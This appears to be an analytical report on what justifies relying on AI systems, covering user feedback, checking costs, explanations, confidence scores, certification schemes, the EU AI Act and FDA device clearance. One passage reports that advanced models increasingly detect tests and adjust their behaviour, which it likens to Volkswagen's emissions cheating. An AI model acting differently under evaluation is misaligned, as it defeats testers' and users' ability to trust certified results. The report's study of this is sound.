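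Some changes are large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both run under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one, and in October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about as much. Different teams ran the two tests, but an older model, ChatGPT-4o, scored about the same in both, so differences in method probably don't explain the reversal. This change was an improvement, but a model that has long given a user good answers could also get worse.

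After an update, a user's experience with earlier versions still has some value, because a company that has improved its product several times will probably do so again. But that is a reason to trust the company's testing, and the user's own experience is no longer enough by itself.

### Which uses give feedback

Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. Medical care and legal advice are standard examples. With AI, it makes more sense to classify each use than the whole system, because one chatbot can give directions and legal advice in the same conversation.

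| Use | What the user soon learns | What may stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions | Whether she arrived | Whether another route was faster or safer |
| Writing code | Whether it runs and passes her tests | Security holes and rare failures |
| Medical advice | Whether she feels better | Whether the advice was the reason, and what it missed |
| Legal drafting | Whether the document reads well | Whether it will hold up in a dispute |
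| Personal advice | How things turned out | How they would have turned out otherwise |

Code seems to give users the best feedback, since a crash is a clear sign of a fault, but users learn only about the faults that someone tests for. In a small trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a model wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. A hobbyist who only checked that the program ran would probably not have noticed.

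Recovery is often weaker evidence of good medical advice than it seems, because most minor complaints clear up whatever the patient does. Suppose a rash is gone within a week 95% of the time after good advice and 90% of the time after bad advice. Each recovery then multiplies the odds that the advice was good by less than 1.06, and it would take about 43 recoveries to multiply them by 10. A patient who has recovered three times after asking a chatbot may feel that she has tested it, but she has learned almost nothing about whether its advice is good.

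Feedback on legal drafting may come years later or never, since most contracts don't end up in court. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her partner can't go back and try the other choice. Jones and colleagues make similar points about career advice, job applications and political questions, where feedback may be slow, hard to interpret or missing.

The premise that users lack feedback is about right for most medical, legal and personal advice, but overstated for directions and much everyday coding. Who should do the checking also depends on how much harm an error can do.

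### Pooling users' experience

If 300 people each check one answer in one day, together they collect as much evidence as one person checking five answers a week collects in 60 weeks. Pooling these checks would also make updates to the AI much less of a problem, because a popular chatbot's users could build a new record within days. Pooling could work well for uses with clear feedback.

Pooling patients' ratings does little to help evaluate diagnoses they can't check, because a thousand satisfied patients who would have recovered anyway are not much better evidence than one. Those ratings may also reward the wrong qualities. In *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, an experiment on online financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that some people judged the advice by signals unrelated to its quality, and that people tended to stay with the same adviser.

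Pooled reports also give a poor estimate of how often a system fails. Nobody knows how many errors went unreported, and people who were harmed may be more likely to report an error than people who weren't. Drug regulators have the same problem with the side effects doctors and patients report. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Reports are more useful for revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

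Reputation might still separate good systems from bad ones eventually. *Pundits and Quacks* (Rudiger and Vigier, 2014) presents a mathematical model of traders who decide whether to follow a financial expert. In the model, the market almost always learns the expert's true ability in the long run, but feedback can break down for a while before that, and a poor expert can keep a good reputation. A chatbot version that lasts eight weeks may be withdrawn before its reputation reflects its quality. Pooled user reports would be of little use unless someone checked a sample of them and recorded which version gave each answer, and users can't supply the version if the company doesn't disclose it.

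## Time and expertise: what interface design can do

A user who never finds out whether an AI's answers were right can still check each one before acting on it, if she has the time and knows what to look for. According to the institutional argument, most users lack either the time or the expertise, and explanations, confidence scores and prompts can't make up for that. Experiments only partly support the claim about interfaces.

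### What a check costs

It makes sense to check an answer when the loss a user expects from an error is greater than the cost of looking for one. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability *p*, that acting on a wrong answer costs *L*, and that doing the task herself would cost *T*. A check costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the wrong answers, which she then redoes. Accepting every answer costs her *pL* on average, and checking every answer costs *c* + *p*[*dT* + (1 − *d*)*L*]. Checking is cheaper when

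*c* < *pd*(*L* − *T*)

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI that miscategorises 5% of invoices, and each error costs $40 to fix later. Her time is worth $20 an hour, and she takes 12 minutes to categorise an invoice herself, which costs $4. If she would spot every error and redo those invoices herself, checking an invoice is worth up to 0.05 × ($40 − $4) = $1.80, or 5.4 minutes of her time.

If she can check an invoice only by redoing it, she should accept the AI's answers, because redoing an invoice costs $4 and errors cost her an average of only $2 per invoice. Checking is worthwhile if an aid lets her do it in three minutes, but not if she has to read an explanation for ten minutes, even though that is quicker than redoing the invoice. The table shows how the limit on checking time changes with her circumstances.

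| Situation | Longest check worth making |
| --- | --- |
| 5% of answers are wrong and she spots every error | 5.4 minutes |
| She spots only 30% of the errors | 1.6 minutes |
| Only 1% of answers are wrong | 1.1 minutes |
| She bears only $10 of the $40 loss | 0.9 minutes |

The three-minute aid is worth using only in the first of these situations. Time and expertise are therefore hard to separate, since a novice gains less from each minute of checking and so has less reason to check. A user also has little reason to check if someone else bears most of the loss, as when an employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant. The calculation also assumes that the user knows how often the system is wrong, but users without feedback rarely know this.

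Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way, and tested the idea on 731 people solving mazes. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

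In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were much harder to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, left, up") did no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took so much work. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents per correct answer instead of one cent.

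Over-reliance therefore depends partly on how much effort checking takes and how much the person gains from it. But mazes suit this kind of aid unusually well. Every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone who looked could recognise, so *d* was close to 1.

### Explanations

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. The paper compares the useful cases to a class of computer science problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. The solution to a large maze is quick to check, and so is the answer to a trivia question if the AI quotes a sentence containing it from a trusted source. But when an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, a judge can't verify the prediction from a list of the factors that counted most in it.

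Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. Only five did, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld knew the results when they sorted them, which may have made the pattern look neater than it is.

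Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer whether or not the user asks. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 participants answer difficult questions with help from a fictional model, whose answers the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity. Participants accepted an answer more often if it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

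Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. People accepted wrong answers with these explanations less often than wrong answers with no explanation. A careful reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, but only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would largely give up on explaining AI to users. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than 40 authors, they want the field to stop using after-the-fact explanations to build users' trust, and to have qualified experts verify and certify systems instead. They point out that such explanations often come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the original. They argue that if the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not have been a black box.

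This is a good objection if an explanation is meant to reveal how a system works, but it is weaker against showing the route through the maze. Fok and Weld consider this kind of faithfulness largely irrelevant to individual decisions, because a user can check a proposed solution without knowing how the AI found it.

### Links to evidence

Kim and colleagues also tested clickable sources, which helped people separate right answers from wrong ones better than explanations did. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations, and less likely to accept wrong ones. However, participants opened a link only 22–28% of the time, according to *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues had also made sure that the sources were accurate, whereas earlier research they cite found that AI search engines often give inaccurate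 sources and make claims that their sources don't support.

Warren and colleagues made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen as the answer. Their 208 participants saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two documents that they could open with a click. They had to decide whether to use the verdict or call for more research. This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

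Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding a written explanation made no reliable difference to these figures, but about 56% of people who saw one opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Participants could call for more research without having to do it, so a journalist on a deadline might accept more wrong verdicts.

Participants who reported more trust in the AI made less use of the evidence (*r* = −0.29). This is weak evidence that the people who most need to check are the least likely to do so, because trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation and Warren and colleagues measured it after the task. Since half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, reading the evidence may have lowered people's trust, rather than low trust leading them to read it.

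An explanation can also direct the user to evidence she already has. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI systems. On bonus questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, with confidence scores and explanations, and chose a final answer.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so the AIs may have cited clues more often on easier questions. Players also favoured explanations with quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

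### Confidence scores and expressions of doubt

A good confidence score saves time because the user can check the doubtful outputs first. Suppose the AI processes 100 invoices for the bookkeeper, gets five wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. If four of the five errors are among those 20, she can catch them in an hour, while checking all 100 invoices would take five hours. If the AI marks 20 invoices at random, she can expect to catch one error in that hour.

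People respond to confidence scores whether or not the scores are informative. Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the AI was equally accurate whether its certainty was high or low. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and only 47% of the low-certainty ones.

Confidence scores from different systems may not be comparable either. One question in the quiz tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Teams seldom chose an answer for its confidence score, and when they did, they were right only 52% of the time.

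A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 52% of the time when it began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

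Designers can therefore change how much people rely on a chatbot by changing a few words. But the same paper describes language models as reluctant to express uncertainty.

### Telling users about limitations

Developers can also explain a system's weaknesses before anyone uses it, which takes the user's time only once. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that most influenced the assessment.

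Beforehand, one group received only basic information, and others also saw examples of confident assessments, unconfident ones or both. Another group learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photo could greatly change the AI's assessment. Ventura and colleagues then compared people's trust with six measures of the AI's performance.

The examples had little effect. Compared with basic information alone, the warning about blurring and rotation changed how closely people's trust in individual assessments matched the AI's performance, but only on three of the six measures. People's trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which fits the experiments on feedback by Jones and colleagues, because participants never learned which lesions were melanomas. The results concern how people felt about the assessments, since nobody had to act on them.

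### Making users answer first

Some designs force users to think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by making them wait for an explanation or commit to their own answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced over-reliance. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues note, the designs also made people less likely to follow correct advice, and people performed best with those they liked and trusted least.

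These prompts work by taking away some of the time that a user saves by not thinking, but they don't make checking any quicker. If the bookkeeper has to categorise every invoice before she sees the AI's answer, she spends $4 to avoid an average loss of $2. This would be worthwhile if each error cost $400, because the average loss would then be $20.

Answering first might also make people stick with a mistake. In the quiz tournament, teams that started with a wrong answer usually switched if an AI offered the right one. But when one of the two AIs repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt a correct answer 64.5% of the time. Every team had to answer first, so the results don't show whether teams would have done better if they had seen the AIs' answers straight away.

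### The record across 96 papers

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 papers about attempts to match people's trust to what a system could do. Confidence displays and reliability updates often helped, but some added to people's workload, and unreliable cues led to over-trust. Results for explanations were mixed.

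One promising approach is to cue users only when they seem to be relying on the system too much or too little. Okamura and Yamada, whose work the survey describes, found that people who received these cues did better than people who saw information about the system's performance all the time. This takes less of the user's attention, but the software needs an estimate of its own accuracy at that moment.

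The survey provides less evidence about ordinary use. None of the papers reported a field study, few involved expert participants, and only two were about medicine. Wischnewski and colleagues left out many health papers whose authors tried to increase trust without considering whether the system deserved it.

The most common way of measuring calibration is also weak. Researchers compare people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one, and count it as a success if people trust the reliable one more. People could pass this test and still trust both systems far too much.

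### When the user doesn't know what to ask

In most of these experiments, people judged answers to questions that someone else had framed. A person who consults a chatbot about her health also has to know what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Participants imagined themselves as the patient in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. They named medical conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, and each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

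| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

Part of the problem was what people told the chatbots. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user began with an incomplete description of the case. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

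People also had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Some failures would have been almost impossible for a user to notice. Two people sent the chatbot very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is dangerous bleeding around the brain. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would produce the opposite advice.

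The gap between people and models partly reflects the design of the trial. The models working alone received a complete description of the case written by doctors, which a real patient would rarely provide. Participants were also not ill, and real symptoms might have made them more careful or more anxious. The models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. A newer chatbot might ask about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, which could make up for some of the user's lack of expertise. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better models will improve users' results.

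They also had language models play the patients, which would be a cheaper way to test a chatbot. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their success in a given scenario did not predict how well people would do in it, so finding out how the public will fare with a medical chatbot requires testing it on members of the public.

### Where interface measures work

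The quiz tournament's results are much more favorable to interface design. Teams started with the right answer 43% of the time and finished with it 82% of the time. Even someone who always knew which of a team's two AIs to believe would have been right only 78% of the time. Players' success rate at choosing between AIs that disagreed also rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

These players had advantages that a worried patient lacks. They were experienced at this kind of quiz, they could compare each answer with the clues in the question, and they could see during the matches how well the AIs were doing. Together with the other experiments, their success suggests four conditions under which interface measures are likely to work:

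- **The answer is cheap to check.** A user can quickly look up a clause that an AI quotes from a contract, but she can't look up whether a borrower will default.
- **She knows enough to recognise an error.** An explanation of some computer code may help a programmer find a fault and only reassure someone who can't read the code.
- **She doesn't have too many answers to check.** At three minutes each, 20 answers a day take an hour, and 100 take most of a working day.
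- **Confidence is lower for wrong answers.** She can then spend her time on the answers most likely to be wrong.

Meeting the last condition can help with the volume of work, as it did for the bookkeeper with 20 doubtful invoices, but it can't replace knowledge of the subject.

A user can often judge whether an answer is easy to check and whether she has time to check it, but she can't tell from the screen whether a confidence score of 90% means the system is right nine times out of ten. To find out, someone has to compare the scores with how often the system is right over many cases, and repeat the comparison when the system changes. Confidence scores can save users a lot of time, but only if someone else has done this testing first.

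## What a test or certificate must do to justify reliance

Testing by someone else can give users the evidence they lack, but only if the test is good and they can understand the result.

### Six conditions

A user has institutional warrant for relying on a system for a given use if:

1. The test covered that use, in conditions like hers.
2. The tester was competent, and independent of the company that sells the system.
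3. Systems that are unfit for the use usually fail the test.
4. The result still holds for the version she is using.
5. She can find out which product, and which use of it, the tester approved.
6. Someone has to answer for the mistake if the tester approves a bad system.

Certifiers can easily test the wrong thing. One who tested medical chatbots without users would have missed the poor results that Bean and colleagues found when members of the public used the chatbots.

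A vague certificate can also mislead people even when the test was good. "Tested for safety" on a chatbot's home page might mean only that the chatbot refuses to explain how to make explosives, but a user with chest pain could easily think it covers medical advice.

Accountability matters because a certifier who answers to nobody could be right, but the user can't check the work. If certifiers lose money or their licence when they approve bad products, she has some reason to think they are careful, even if she knows nothing about their methods. Independence helps for the same reason, though it is hard to secure when the manufacturer pays the certifier.

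### What counts as a certificate

Companies offer customers several easily confused kinds of evidence. Standards bodies reserve the word "certification" for a statement by a third party, independent of both the supplier and the customer.

| Evidence | What someone examines | Who vouches for it | What it may lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certification | A product, against a stated standard | An outside body | Coverage of uses outside the standard |
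| Audit | A system or a company's records, against chosen criteria | Internal or outside auditors | A pass mark, or any consequence for failing |
| Benchmark score | A model's answers to a fixed set of questions | Whoever ran the benchmark, often the developer | A link to any particular use |
| Supplier's declaration | A product, against a stated standard | The supplier | Independence |
| Management-system certificate | A company's procedures | An outside body | Any test of the product |

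ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, belongs in the last row. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assessing risks and assigning responsibilities. A certificate shows that a company has such procedures and follows them. It is no evidence that a particular chatbot gets drug doses right, although well-run companies probably make better products on average.

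*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) rated ten such instruments as strong, partial or absent on several dimensions. It rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on assurance but absent on measuring a system's impact and on giving buyers a usable signal. HELM Safety, a benchmark from Stanford, scored well on measurement but also gave buyers no usable signal. These ratings are judgments based on public documents.

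Audits have a different weakness. Ojewale and colleagues, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, analysed 435 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found that many of the tools helped with evaluation, but the institutions needed to impose consequences based on an auditor's findings were largely missing.

### How much a pass is worth

Call a system "fit" if it makes errors no more often than a given use allows. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a system is fit once it has passed a test:

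P(fit | pass) = P(pass | fit) × P(fit) / [P(pass | fit) × P(fit) + P(pass | unfit) × P(unfit)]

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 systems are fit, and that a test passes 95% of the fit ones and 20% of the unfit ones. Then 665 fit systems and 60 unfit ones pass, so a certified system has a 665/725 chance of being fit, or about 92%. If the test instead passes 80% of the unfit systems, 240 of them pass, and the chance falls to 665/905, or about 73%, compared with the 70% a user would estimate without knowing about the certificate.

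| Share of systems that are fit | Share of unfit systems that pass | Chance that a certified system is fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2% | 99% |
| 70% | 20% | 92% |
| 70% | 80% | 73% |
| 30% | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 80% | 34% |

Retakes weaken a test. If companies can submit the same system up to three times, and the results are independent, an unfit system with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 49% chance of passing at least once. The 92% then drops to 83%.

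A certifier could publish its pass rate, but a lax test and a strict one can have similar rates. The lax test above passes about 90% of applicants, and 73% of the systems it certifies are fit. If 95% of applicants were fit, the strict test would pass about 91%, and 99% of the systems it certified would be fit. To tell the two tests apart, someone has to send the certifier systems with known faults and see whether they fail, or count how many certified systems later go wrong.

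### Relying on systems that nobody understands

A test can show that a system works without showing why. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Durán and Formanek defended relying on such evidence for computer simulations too long for anyone to follow step by step. They drew on reliabilism, the theory, associated with the philosopher Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

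Durán and Formanek called their version computational reliabilism. Scientists may believe a simulation's results without following its steps if they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable. That evidence can come from checks on the code, comparisons with real data, tests of whether the results hold under small changes in the assumptions, the record of similar simulations, and experts' knowledge of the subject.

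London made a similar case for medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies moods. London also argued that medical theories are often wrong, so a plausible explanation is a poor substitute for a trial. He wanted regulators to limit AI systems to tasks on which their accuracy has been tested.

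One objection is that past reliability may not carry over to a new setting. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, but a model trained on one hospital's scans may do badly with another's scanner. Understanding how something works helps people predict such failures. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug from the body can foresee trouble for a patient with kidney disease, even if no trial included such patients. London's restriction to tested tasks answers much of this objection, but it also narrows the defence, because a new setting may need a new test.

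Reliability also depends on which cases one counts, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a test of seven AI platforms on questions about the US midterm elections. About 5% of all answers contained a clear factual error. On voting logistics, such as deadlines and polling days, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and for Anthropic's Claude one in three were. The definitions of error differ slightly, but someone asking Claude about a registration deadline shouldn't rely on the 5% figure. She needs the error rate for the narrowest group of similar questions on which a tester has enough data.

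### What testing cannot show

Some systems have to be so reliable that no test could run long enough to confirm it. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish rates this low. By the rule of three, showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 340 years on a thousand.

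Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a tester begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, and then sees *t* hours without a failure. The chance of another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A system that has run perfectly for a year has, on that record alone, only an even chance of running perfectly for another. Aircraft engineers add other evidence, such as backup systems and analysis of how each part could fail. Such analysis is much harder for a neural network, because nobody designed its parts one by one.

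Most AI products don't need such extreme reliability, but popular ones can still be hard to test. Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million medical questions a day. If one answer in a million is dangerous, ten people a day receive dangerous advice. To show that the rate is no higher than that, doctors would have to check three million answers and find none dangerous. At two minutes an answer, this would take 100,000 hours. About 310 doctors working full-time could finish in eight weeks, but the company may have released a new version by then.

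General-purpose models also have no fixed use to test. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting. If a tester sampled conversations in proportion to use and a third of the election answers were wrong, those errors would lower Claude's overall score by only 0.17 percentage points. A certifier can avoid hiding such errors by approving a product for one narrow use, such as checking invoices, or by publishing a separate result for each use it tests. With either approach, people can still ask about something the certifier didn't test.

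Systems can also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. With AI, this may happen without anyone intending it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. They add that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, no longer considers capability testing before release sufficient. Testers can respond by examining records of real use or making their tests harder to recognise, but an undetected difference in behaviour would undermine even a long and careful test.

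### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The voting test shows what outsiders can find and what limits them. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from Dewey Digital, a consultancy. Dewey Digital took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. In the October sample, 5.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

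Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who received this answer would have had no reason to doubt it until the deadline had passed. Asking two or three questions would not have shown her that Claude got one voting question in three wrong, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had worked partly through its API, the direct connection programmers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit replied that it had checked the API's answers against the website's and found them comparable. Anthropic also said it had recently changed its website's default instructions to improve how Claude handles requests for voting advice.

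The test does well on several of the six conditions. The nonprofit wasn't selling a chatbot, and the results separated good platforms from bad ones. Coverage is less certain, since people may phrase questions to a chatbot differently from how they phrase a Google search. An English-only test would also have missed that 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

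The dispute over versions is the hardest to settle from outside. Anthropic is best placed to know which safeguards run where, and it said only that some may have been inactive. The nonprofit's comparison was internal. A certifier with a legal right to information could have made Anthropic identify the consumer version and then tested that. It could also have required corrections, whereas the nonprofit could only publish its results and hope that the companies responded. (Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.)

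Even so, the test was good enough to act on. A voter needs much less evidence to stop relying on a chatbot for her registration deadline than to start, because she can look the deadline up on an official website in a minute or two. If the safeguards really were missing from the test and she was wrong to stop, she has lost only that time.

### What people make of labels

Most people will never read a test report, so certifiers often summarise the result in a label. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Scharowski and colleagues, combined 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people. Labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about the system's performance. For most decisions about whether to rely on a system, performance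 matters more than privacy.

*In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Wischnewski and colleagues, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, whose trust increased. Participants most wanted someone to verify the system, but the seals showing that this had been done were the ones they understood least.

More trust is an improvement only if the label is hard to get. A better experiment would show some people a label from a strict certifier and others a label from a lax one, tell each group how often its certifier passes bad products, and test whether only the strict label changed people's behavior. If people responded equally to both, labels would help a bad company about as much as a good one.

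Professionals also consider who issues a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners a label for an image-recognition model, based on the EU's energy labels for appliances. The practitioners liked its simplicity. The label's usability and the credibility of the labelling body affected their trust most. One compared it to shopping for a washing machine and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". They disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. Some misunderstood parts of the label, although 11 of the 16 had built or trained models.

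### A proposal for independent certification

In a July 2026 paper, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for a new kind of certificate. They see AI as a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Buyers discount every company's claims, so a company that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for it. Investors have the same trouble. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% expected companies with better responsible-AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good.

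The proposed scheme would have to:

- produce results that buyers can compare across systems;
- evaluate systems in real use, including the interface and the people using them;
- measure benefits as well as risks;
- have governance independent of the AI industry;
- turn the results into a signal that buyers understand.

The certificate would have tiers, like LEED, the rating system for green buildings. Companies could reach the base tier by having an outsider verify evidence that many already collect. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of benefit.

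Papakonstantinou and colleagues defend voluntary certification against the objection that law has more authority. They argue that law sets the minimum and often arrives late, while certifiers can start sooner and check more. They take the worry that buyers may not care more seriously, and propose building certificates into purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices. SOC 2, an auditing standard for data security, spread this way when large customers began to demand it. Connecticut is also testing part of the idea through a law signed in June 2026, which creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

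The demand for evidence from real use would fix one of the worst gaps in current testing. The tiers are more worrying, because good documentation can't make up for an AI system's wrong drug doses the way good insulation can make up for a green building's poor water use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would give an entry-level certificate to a system that does well on safety and transparency but has no long-term evidence yet. A hospital's purchasing department might understand that distinction, but a patient who sees only the badge probably won't, so the badge would need to state the approved use as well as the tier.

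### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The Act calls this conformity assessment, but in most cases it works more like a supplier's declaration than a certificate.

The Act lists eight areas in which a standalone system may count as high-risk. In seven of them, including hiring, education and access to credit, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, an outside body must assess the system unless the provider has followed approved technical standards. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under the rules for that product, often by an outside body.

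Self-assessment does not meet the condition of independence, but the law gives providers some reason to be honest. Authorities can demand their documents, and a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers will also have to monitor systems after sale, report serious incidents, and repeat the assessment after a substantial change. How much this protects a job applicant depends on how often authorities check providers' declarations, and there is no record of that yet.

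These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and AI inside regulated products has until August 2028. The requirements, including risk management and human oversight, remain. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time.

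The EU AI Act's duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. A company must therefore tell a job applicant when she is chatting with a machine, but until December 2027 the Act doesn't require anyone to assess the software that ranks her application.

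## FDA clearance of AI-enabled medical devices

While the EU's high-risk rules are still to come, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been authorising medical devices that use AI since 1995. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. This long record makes medicine a good place to examine how much people can learn about an AI product from a regulator's decision.

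### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The table gives the three routes and how many AI devices had taken each by July 2023, as counted in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025).

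| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI devices (of 691) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 668 |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, given the controls the FDA sets for that kind of device | 20 |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials | 3 |

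For 510(k) clearance, a company must name a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and show that its own device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines the device's class and its "special controls", the extra requirements for that kind of device. The company has to test its software, but doesn't always have to test it prospectively on patients.

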